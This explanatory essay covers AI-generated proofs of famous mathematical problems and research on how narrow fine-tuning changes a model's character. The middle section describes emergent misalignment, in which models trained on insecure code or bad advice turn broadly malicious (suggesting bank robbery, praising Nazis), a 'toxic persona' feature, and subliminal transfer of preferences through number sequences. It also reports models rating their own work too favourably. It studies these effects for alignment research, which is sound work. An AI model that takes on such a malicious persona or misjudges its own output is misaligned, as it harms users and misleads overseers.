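OpenAI's staff guided the search by encouraging the groups to try different approaches, using the company's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful findings, and passing these on to other groups. The OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares this role to a bumble bee's in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

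### Whose idea it was

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years trying to produce blowup with an outside force, while most of the field relied on computer simulations. They built a flow from infinitely many layers, each finer than the last. The flow blew up, but the force it needed was not smooth. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used language models to extend this method. They obtained a smooth force for three simpler sets of equations, including Euler's, and announced their results the night before OpenAI did.

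Buckmaster argues that almost nobody else was approaching the problem through a smooth force, and that a model given only the problem statement would not find this approach in a few days. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions, and says he got no answer. He also says that OpenAI first told him the model had simply been given the problem, and that he learned only during the call that its staff had played a larger role. He stresses that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and that he is not accusing anyone.

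OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work. In its announcement, the company said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that anonymized data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models. It also said that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. OpenAI says the agents considered a smooth force because the official problem statement allows one.

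The proofs are related but different. Terence Tao (2026) explains that in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, the larger flow amplifies small waves, which barely affect it until they take over just before the blowup. The ripples in OpenAI's proof also grow by drawing on the larger flow, but they serve to push back on it, and the vortex produces the infinite speed. The European Mathematical Society (2026) calls OpenAI's strategy closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and their colleague Fan Zheng. On this evidence, people had the idea of using a force, while the agents may have contributed much of the specific construction.

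In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI to prove blowup with no outside force. Even their proof followed what Tao (2026) calls, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, "one of the expected paths". They used a computer to build an approximate solution and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

### A sum with no shortcut

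The determinant of a 2-by-2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. Larger determinants have a shortcut that keeps the number of steps manageable, and the VP versus VNP problem is whether permanents have one too.

Without a shortcut, the permanent of a 20-by-20 table is a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 products. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute permanents in a polynomial number of steps, meaning at most n^k for some fixed k. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives Anthropic's lower limit, which for a fixed number c is:

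2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

The exponent on the right grows slowly with n, but it eventually exceeds any fixed k. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the exponent would reach 3 when n is about 134 million. A large gap remains between the proven bound and the best known method, which takes around 2^n steps.

Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases and uses diagonalization in one of them. Diagonalization is a 19th-century technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. For example, you can construct a number missing from a list of decimals by choosing a first digit that differs from the first number's first digit, a second digit that differs from the second number's second digit, and so on. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book". He thinks both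 companies' proofs use it after a difficult step that compresses the computation.

A well-known research programme had attacked the problem through algebraic geometry, whereas Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. The model's biases may have led it away from a route that attracted people. But specialists knew diagonalization well, and the compression made it work here. Tom Gur of Cambridge University said the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). The similarity of the two companies' proofs is also ambiguous, since it could come from biases the models share or from the problem having only one manageable route.

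### Colouring the plane

Suppose you want to colour every point of an infinite flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. How many colours do you need?

For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four by finding 1,581 points that cannot be coloured with four colours. OpenAI's system has now ruled out five. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch recalls in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026) that he assumed the system had searched for a larger set of points.

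The proof took a different approach, based on measurable colourings, in which the points of each colour form a set with a well-defined area. This excludes the most irregular patterns. The proof shows that any colouring with five colours would lead to another that is measurable in a weaker sense, and that no colouring of this second kind exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings since at least 1981, but had not used them to settle the question for all colourings. Gasarch considers this a new approach to a problem on which searching had reached its limit.

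### Four explanations

| Explanation | Features of a proof that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Different inductive biases | Steps that specialists find unnatural even after they understand them |
| Breadth of memory | Known tools from fields that few people have mastered together |
| Volume of search | Many failed attempts, and success that depends on the number of agents |
| Training against automatic checking | Correct arguments that are badly explained, and success mainly where a computer can check the answer |

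Memory could explain several of the results. The Navier–Stokes proof combines tools from different kinds of research on fluids. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Tao, a very early look at that proof suggests that it uses the full power of two highly technical areas, the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. An earlier system, AlphaEvolve, helped mathematicians match or slightly improve the best known results on 59 of 67 problems. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano says an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. His team, which lacked expertise in many of the fields, needed a day or two.

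People also do mathematics by combining known ideas. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) makes fun of the claim that AI "merely" does this while most mathematicians come up with new ideas. Memory gives a model more ideas to combine, but doesn't explain how it picks a combination that works.

Search explains part of that. The plane-colouring result was one of 372 solutions that OpenAI released on 6 October. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that these were under 10% of the problems OpenAI had given its system, so the system must have tried more than 3,700. But a large search can't succeed without good candidates, and the plane-colouring proof shows that the candidates included whole strategies and not just bigger calculations. OpenAI could separate the effect of search from the quality of the candidates by running the same model on problems it has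 already solved, with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and no access to the published solutions. If success fell steeply as the number of agents fell, search would account for more of the success.

An automatic checker can reject a model's wrong proofs, and rewards for passing the check can train the model to write correct ones. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI reports using Lean only after the agents had a proof, so the Lean check does not explain how they found it. OpenAI's announcement does not describe how it trained the model to do mathematics, but the model's writing is what we would expect if training rewarded correctness much more than clarity. Buckmaster calls the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". In *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians invite volunteers to rewrite OpenAI's papers because the papers can be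 hard to follow and can leave out citations. Tao (2026) writes in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that solving famous problems is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding.

A simpler success from 2022 isolates the effect of training. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, by Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, reports two experiments. In one, people guessed the next token of ordinary text. In the other, they judged how likely one of two candidate tokens was to be the real one. People did worse than even small models in both. The models used no search, and nobody would say they understood the texts better than the people. But they had practised on billions of tokens, and the text supplied the right answer after each guess. People read for meaning and rarely need to predict whether a writer will choose "big"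 or "large".

### Evidence for a different bias

The best evidence of a different inductive bias comes from a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximation is as hard as solving a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, read the proof on the night it came out. The proof depends on a new code, a way of writing information with built-in redundancy. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her calling it "some alien craziness". She still thought there might be a proof using a different code that she considered natural. If so, the model used a strange construction when a more human one was available, as a learner with different biases would.

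Her judgement was a first impression of a badly written paper, and nobody has yet found the more natural proof. People also call each other's constructions bizarre until they get used to them. Her judgement would count for more if she and other specialists still found the code unnatural after rewriting the proof clearly.

People's biases may also affect which statements they try to prove. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps, where ω is 3 for the method taught in school. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, remembers colleagues who were extremely confident that the lowest possible ω was 2, but OpenAI's system proved that it is 9/4. Someone who is sure that it is 2 has little reason to look for a proof that it is higher. Similarly, Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations could blow up.

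A company with thousands of agents can avoid this problem by assigning some to each side of a question, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes. The advantage there came from having enough agents to ignore the field's expectations, not from the model being better at predicting which side was right.

Specialists disagree about how far this can go. P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow compares using language models on it to having cavemen work together to reach the moon, because too many of the necessary ideas are missing, but Aaronson feels that a proof is not far off. Fortnow has underestimated AI before. In 2022 he thought that systems able to fill in the details of his proofs were a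 long way off, and in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he admits that he failed to imagine them finding the proofs themselves.

### The same model at ordinary work

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch's staff. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Performance varied by task, and two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would.

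The Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger internal model and a very large team of agents, so some of the contrast comes from comparing different systems. But GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the models Epoch AI tested, has also produced new mathematics. In the same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, which had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson reports that they wrote that this model had generated all the main ideas. They then checked and simplified the argument.

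The difference between the tasks explains much of this. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and a model makes 10,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

Suppose a model makes 10,000 independent attempts at a problem, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being correct. One correct attempt is enough if a checker can recognize it. If nobody can tell which attempt is best and the model picks one at random, its chance of success is still one in 1,000. Real agents share ideas, so their attempts are not independent, but a checker still helps.

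A mathematical problem specifies exactly what counts as a solution, and an expert or the proof checker Lean can reject a wrong proof. No program can check whether a research report has found the most important pattern in its data, so the model has to judge that itself. Epoch AI found that models judged their own work too favourably. Making more attempts would help little if the model then chose the wrong one.

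The habits that Epoch AI criticized also do less harm in mathematics. Reusing existing ideas is useful when a problem needs a new combination of known tools. Relying on a first attempt matters less when thousands of agents each make one and staff pass the best ideas between them. In the network problem, three experts checked the work and decided what to keep. People who can solve a famous problem can usually also recognize the main point of a report, so we may expect the same of a model.

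Epoch AI's tasks could help test this explanation. Its staff could have a model write 100 versions of the same report, then compare the version the model picks as best with the one they pick. If the staff's pick met their standard and the model's did not, the model's weakness would be in judging the work. If none of the 100 were good enough, the model would also lack ideas or skills the task needs, and better checking would not be enough.

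## Narrow training that changes a model's character

Inductive bias also affects how a model's behaviour and apparent values change when it learns something new. If a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on a few thousand examples about one subject, those examples don't determine how it should behave on other subjects. Since 2025, several experiments have found that models generalise from such training much more broadly than researchers expected.

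### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant helping users with Python code. Each answer contained a security vulnerability that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, some of its answers were malicious. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the model chose leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, which means that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

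Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports misalignment rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The model still answered normally most of the time.

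Two controls helped identify the cause. When the researchers removed the vulnerabilities from the code, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they kept the vulnerabilities but had the user request them for a computer security class. The code in this second control was nearly the same as in the original training data, so the harmful effect depended on what the request implied about the assistant's behaviour.

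Before publishing, the team asked researchers who did not know the result what they expected, and those researchers did not predict it. The post *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans citing this survey in reply to someone who thought the result was obvious. Evans describes the survey as small, so we can't use it to estimate how many researchers overall would have predicted the result.

Later studies found the effect with other training sets and models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of questions on other subjects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with as few as 500 million weights. But the effect can depend on superficial details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model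 almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

### Why a general change may be easier to learn

At least two changes would fit the insecure-code examples. The assistant could become malicious only when it writes Python, or malicious in general. The training set contains only code, so both changes fit it equally well.

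Evans suggests that a generally bad character is more probable than a narrowly bad one, given what a model has learned in pretraining. Ordinary text describes many people who are bad in several ways, but hardly anyone who sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind and honest. The narrow character is a little like "powers of two except 32" in the number game, because it fits the evidence but a learner gives it a low prior.

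A simplified calculation shows how gradient descent could produce this preference. Suppose a model's tendency to give a malicious answer is:

- 3g + n on coding questions
- 3g on all other questions

Here g is how much training has strengthened a bad character that the model could already represent, and n is how much it has built a new habit that applies only to code. Both start at 0, and the training examples require a tendency of 3 on coding questions. Either g = 1 or n = 3 would be enough alone, so the narrow solution takes a change three times as large. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect on the tendency, so g grows three times as fast as n. Training stops at g = 0.9 and n = 0.3. The tendency on all other questions is then 2.7, or 90% of the tendency on code.

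The 3 is invented, but the calculation shows that training can make a model broadly malicious without any example that rewards malice outside code. This requires only that the model already has a strong representation of bad characters and that no example counts against using it.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Neel Nanda and a colleague argue that real models do learn the general solution more easily, because it is more efficient and more stable. A solution is more efficient if it fits the training examples equally well with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable if small disturbances to the weights harm its performance less. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe the group as concluding that broad misalignment is easier to induce than task-specific misalignment.

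Other researchers have looked directly for narrower solutions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes 29 training runs on the same model and data, each with a different schedule for the size of the training steps. No run fitted the training data as well as the ordinary one while behaving better on other subjects. This suggests that ordinary training rarely finds a narrow solution, though one may exist.

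Narrower solutions do exist. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad medical advice but let the training change only the last three layers. The model still learned to give bad medical advice, but its advice on other subjects became less harmful than when training could change every layer. A penalty on large weights made little difference, although such a penalty had pushed the small network that learned modular addition towards its general method.

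Models also learn narrower rules when the examples show where the bad behaviour stops. Evans describes a training set of recipes in which only the fish and seafood dishes contained something poisonous. The resulting model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. In terms of the calculation above, the harmless recipes counted against raising g. Even so, the model generalised from poisoning seafood to stealing cargo, which is much broader than the examples required.

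### Features for bad characters

If pretraining has already given a model a representation of bad characters, researchers should be able to find it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for it in GPT-4o.

They first fine-tuned copies of the model on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Incorrect advice in any of the areas made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same questions did not. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

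The researchers then divided the model's activations into 2.1 million features, the same kind of interpretable unit that researchers used to trace Claude's addition. They narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They measured how active each feature was on 44 questions unrelated to the training, before and after fine-tuning.
2. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had increased.
3. They artificially strengthened these features in the original model and weakened them in the misaligned ones, and kept the ten that changed behaviour most.

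Strengthening the most effective feature, called "toxic persona," made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. The model therefore had no malicious text to imitate, only scores, which contain far less information than written answers. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to adopting a "bad boy persona".

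These experiments show that the features can control misalignment, but fine-tuning also changes much else. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the features that changed most in several models. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, but most of the changed features had no obvious connection to alignment. Many of these dealt with things like the structure of a conversation.

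Nadaf tested whether the bad character exists before fine-tuning. He gave one 14-billion-weight model the same responses twice, introducing the speaker once as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the directions in which its activations differed. He then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was trained on. The experiment shows that the narrow and broad behaviours depend on the same part of the model, but not how to train the narrow behaviour without the broad one.

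Nadaf also found that earlier training had not left the model's character loosely fixed, so this does not explain why character is easy to change. Moving the weights in the directions associated with character disturbed the model's existing behaviour about seven times as steeply as moving them in random directions.

### Old bird names and harmless facts

Emergent misalignment starts from training on bad behaviour, but training on harmless examples can also change a model's character. Evans's group calls this weird generalization. In one experiment, they trained a model on about 200 examples in which a user asked for the name of a bird and the assistant gave a name used in the 19th century but rarely today. When asked for a recent invention, the model might then name the electric telegraph. It also expressed 19th-century views about women. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks,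 Lindsey and Olah, 2026), this kind of training can also lead a model to say that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889.

The examples fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone from the 19th century would". The second rule covers much more than birds, but it may be more familiar, because pretraining text includes many 19th-century writers and few modern writers who are old-fashioned only in how they name birds. Evans says the effect does not appear in every model and that his group does not know why.

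A second experiment fine-tuned a model on 90 innocuous facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music. No single fact identified him, and the training set excluded politics. The model nevertheless gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views.

The size principle helps to explain how harmless facts can add up. Suppose each answer would suit one person in five, and that the answers are independent of one another. The fraction of people who fit 14 answers is then:

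(1/5)^14 ≈ 1 in 6.1 billion

Ninety answers are far more than enough, even if many of them overlap. Evans says about 70 also worked, and fewer might too.

Someone who read the 200 bird names could also guess when their author lived, and a historian might recognize Hitler from the 90 facts. But nobody who memorized old bird names would start to believe that the telegraph was new. People can learn about a speaker without taking on that speaker's beliefs or identity, whereas this kind of fine-tuning changes the answers the model gives as itself.

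### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. Evans's group gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers that might refer to owls and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. According to 80,000 Hours, the student then showed a preference for owls about 60% of the time.

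The numbers apparently contained no code that a reader could learn. The transfer worked well when teacher and student came from the same original model, but not when one was, say, a GPT model and the other a Llama model. Evans's explanation is that a network's preferences and its choice of numbers depend partly on the same weights, so changing the teacher to like owls slightly changes the numbers it writes, and training the student on those numbers shifts its weights in a similar direction. Evans doubts that a person who developed a passion for owls would choose different numbers.

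Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, investigated when this happens. In one experiment, they told Qwen2.5-7B to love wolves, collected 10,000 number sequences it generated, and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. The share of the copy's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

The effect depended strongly on the training method. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a set of added weights, and the preference was strongest when that set was of moderate size. It was weak when the set was very small or very large, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. A plausible reason is that a student model with enough trainable weights can learn the number patterns without changing its animal preference, while a more restricted one can only learn them through a change that affects both.

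The result also depended on context. Each training conversation began with the model's standard introduction, "You are Qwen". When the researchers left this out of the test, only 12.9% of the answers mentioned wolves.

Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA. That may be too general, because Evans says his group also found it in tiny networks that recognize handwriting. But the wolf experiment shows that whether the same numbers change a model's preferences depends on which weights training can change, so the training data alone can't explain the effect.

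### Selecting a character

Emergent misalignment and the bird names also have a more human-like explanation, since people infer character from single acts. Someone who sees a programmer secretly put a vulnerability into a customer's code will probably trust the programmer less in other matters too.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, build on this idea in their persona selection model. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting what people write requires some model of the people. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which answers users' questions. In this model, each new training example is evidence about the Assistant, so one can predict its effect by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

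On this view, insecure code is evidence of malice if nobody asked for it, but of helpfulness if it was written for a class. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying, but a good actor if praised for playing a bully in a school play.

Several findings about models' internals support this view. The toxic persona feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another study found that the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters already exists in models before they become assistants. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that representations of characters appeared early in the pretraining of one 7-billion-weight model and then remained stable.

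The persona selection model is a claim about inductive bias, namely that language models acquire a prior over characters from human text. Under that prior, "bad only at code" would be an unlikely character, which is also Evans's view. On this account, the prior should also be roughly the one a reader of the same text would have. This similarity is untested, because none of these studies measured what else people would expect of the speaker after seeing the same evidence.

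Subliminal learning is difficult to explain this way. A list of numbers doesn't suggest that whoever wrote it loves wolves, and if it did, a student from a different family of models should have acquired the preference too. Marks and colleagues also discuss unhuman mistakes, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry", which they attribute to the underlying model's limited ability to portray a human-like character. This explanation is reasonable, but it could account for almost any strange behaviour, which makes the view harder to refute.

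### Predicting the effect of a new training set

These explanations lead to different predictions about a new training set. Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that training affects the model's answer to a question more when the original model represents that question more like the training questions.

| View | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| General solutions are easier to learn | Behaviour spreads to other subjects unless the examples show where it should stop | No narrow solution in 29 ordinary runs, but a narrower one when only late layers could change |
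| Persona selection | The model becomes more like whoever would give these answers to these requests | Requesting the insecure code mostly removed the effect in GPT-4o, but not in a smaller model |
| Similarity to the training data | Questions that the model represents like the training questions are affected most | A strong correlation in 12 combinations of model and data |

Nadaf studied the smaller model. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. This is the reverse of what persona selection predicts. But the rates are low, and Evans says that weaker models respond less to the insecure-code data, possibly because they don't understand why the code is harmful. The first training step did push Nadaf's model slightly harder towards misalignment when nobody had requested the vulnerabilities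 than when someone had.

To test their explanation, Li and colleagues averaged a model's activations on the training questions before fine-tuning and measured how far each of 822 other questions was from that average. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give the most harmful answers to the nearest questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This correlation looks stronger than it would for single questions, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that worked best.

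They argue that this pattern is evidence against the models having acquired a general evil persona. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, but individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. The two explanations are compatible, because a model could adopt a bad character more readily on questions that resemble its training.

Their results on format are harder to reconcile with persona selection. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, kept the content but changed how far the misalignment spread. Moving from advice to code reduced the spread considerably. A reader would probably judge the speaker's character about the same in both formats, so format affects the model more here than it should affect a person.

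Mukherjee and colleagues made numerical predictions. They trained five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. The two rates followed a simple formula:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α were −1 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 16% of questions in the other subject, and a model that gave them to 84% of medical questions would give them to 34% in the other subject.

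The line was similar enough across models to predict one model's results from the others'. In the typical case, it accounted for 94% of the variation in flattery but only 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. However, α and β have to come from earlier experiments on the same two subjects, so the formula can't predict the effect of an entirely new kind of training set.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) attempts that harder task by predicting failures before training, from the training data and the target model. Its signals helped a filter find harmful examples hidden among good ones. Using them to edit real training data often improved scores on a multiple-choice test, but it was unclear whether the models behaved better. The study tests whether such forecasts are useful, not which explanation of the broad generalization is right, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause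 as still contested.

Fine-tuning a model on sincere 19th-century medical advice could separate the explanations, since much of that advice would be harmful today although the people who wrote it meant well. If harmful answers lead models to a generally bad character, the model should become malicious on other subjects. If models adopt the character that best fits the answers, it should become old-fashioned but kind. If similarity to the training data matters most, any change should be strongest on health questions and weakest on unrelated subjects.

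## Why the failures and successes surprise people

Few researchers expected that training a chatbot on insecure code would change its whole character. Many people are also surprised that a program can solve famous mathematical problems and still miscount the mugs in a picture. These surprises depend on what people expected as well as on what the model did.

People form expectations about what someone can do from very little evidence. If a stranger explains a point of calculus correctly, we assume that the stranger can also add. We are nearly always right, because human skills tend to go together. This habit is an inductive bias, because one correct answer fits many combinations of strengths and weaknesses, and people favour those they know from other people.

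### From a hard question to an easy one

Suppose there are two equally common types of people. Strong ones get a certain hard question right 80% of the time and an easy one 98% of the time. Weak ones get the hard question right 10% of the time and the easy one 60%. Before seeing any answers, we should expect a random person to get the easy question right 79% of the time. If the person then gets the hard question right, Bayes' rule gives:

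P(strong | hard question right) = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%

expected accuracy on the easy question = 0.89 × 98% + 0.11 × 60% ≈ 94%

Now suppose there are also two types of language model. One gets the hard question right 80% of the time and the other 10%, perhaps because only the first had similar problems in its training data. Both get the easy question right 79% of the time. A correct answer to the hard question still suggests which type a model is, but it doesn't make the model any more likely to get the easy question right.

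| Expected accuracy | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, before any evidence | 79% | 79% |
| Easy question, after a right answer to the hard one | 94% | 79% |
| Hard question, before any evidence | 45% | 45% |
| Hard question, after a wrong answer to the easy one | 13% | 45% |

Someone who applies the human figures to a model that has solved the hard question will expect it to fail the easy one 6% of the time, but it will fail 21% of the time. Someone who first sees a model fail the easy question will expect too little of it on the hard one. Both surprises come from the mistaken assumption that the human figures apply to models. Training data, tokens and inductive bias could each produce this pattern of results, so surprise alone is poor evidence for any of them.

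### The human generalization function

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make these inferences. They define the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

In the researchers' survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers focused on pairs that seemed likely to change it. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

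The judgments followed a pattern that a program could learn. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to predict whether a person would revise the estimate, based on the text of two questions and whether the first answer was right. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler program that used only whether the first answer was right scored 60%. The 81% is probably too high for ordinary pairs, because the researchers chose the test pairs from those an earlier version of the program had rated most or least likely to change a belief. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

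A better model can do worse when people choose what to use it for. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who tests the first model may sensibly give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. The same user may conclude that the second model can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, in which case it will get a third of them wrong.

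To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the results of eight of them:

score for one question = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the expected chance of a right answer, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. GPT-4 had the best average score when right and wrong answers counted equally, but the worst, 0.379, when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored 0.392 under that second weighting.

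This is weak evidence that people trust better models on the questions those models get wrong. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, and these figures imply that people would give either model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The expectations came from BERT's imitation of people, and the score doesn't account for GPT-4 making fewer mistakes. It is safer to conclude that people would be no better at spotting GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's.

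A smaller test used chemistry and logic questions to compare expectations about people and models directly. Participants did not know whether an answer came from a person or a model, yet their confidence matched accuracy better when the answers came from people. Since they could not have used different assumptions for the two, the difference must come from how people and models perform.

### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

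Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied the assumption that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI, which they call human projection. They measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests by the share of adults who got each one wrong. A 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. But it failed about one in five at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard a problem was for people barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

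People still relied on how hard problems are for humans. The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's results gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, so they expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. When they saw one of its results, they revised their expectations much as in the numerical example. A success changed their expectations more if the problem was hard, and a failure changed them more if it was easy.

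In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between giving a problem to a human or an AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. Humans got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of people ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". On ten problems of each kind, using the AI for everything would give 13.2 right answers on average, only slightly fewer than the 14.4 from the best policy.

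Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with a real chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. One group saw answers that misunderstood the question as a person might, and the other saw stranger answers that parents had rated equally useless. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is more reasonable than advice on baby food. People's trust fell 75% more after the strange answers, and only 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% in the other group. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so at least one group drew the wrong conclusion about its quality.

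### Newer tests and experienced users

No one seems to have directly replicated these experiments with current models and experienced users. In the closest recent test, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find the effect on use that they had expected. Each of 577 people watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded.

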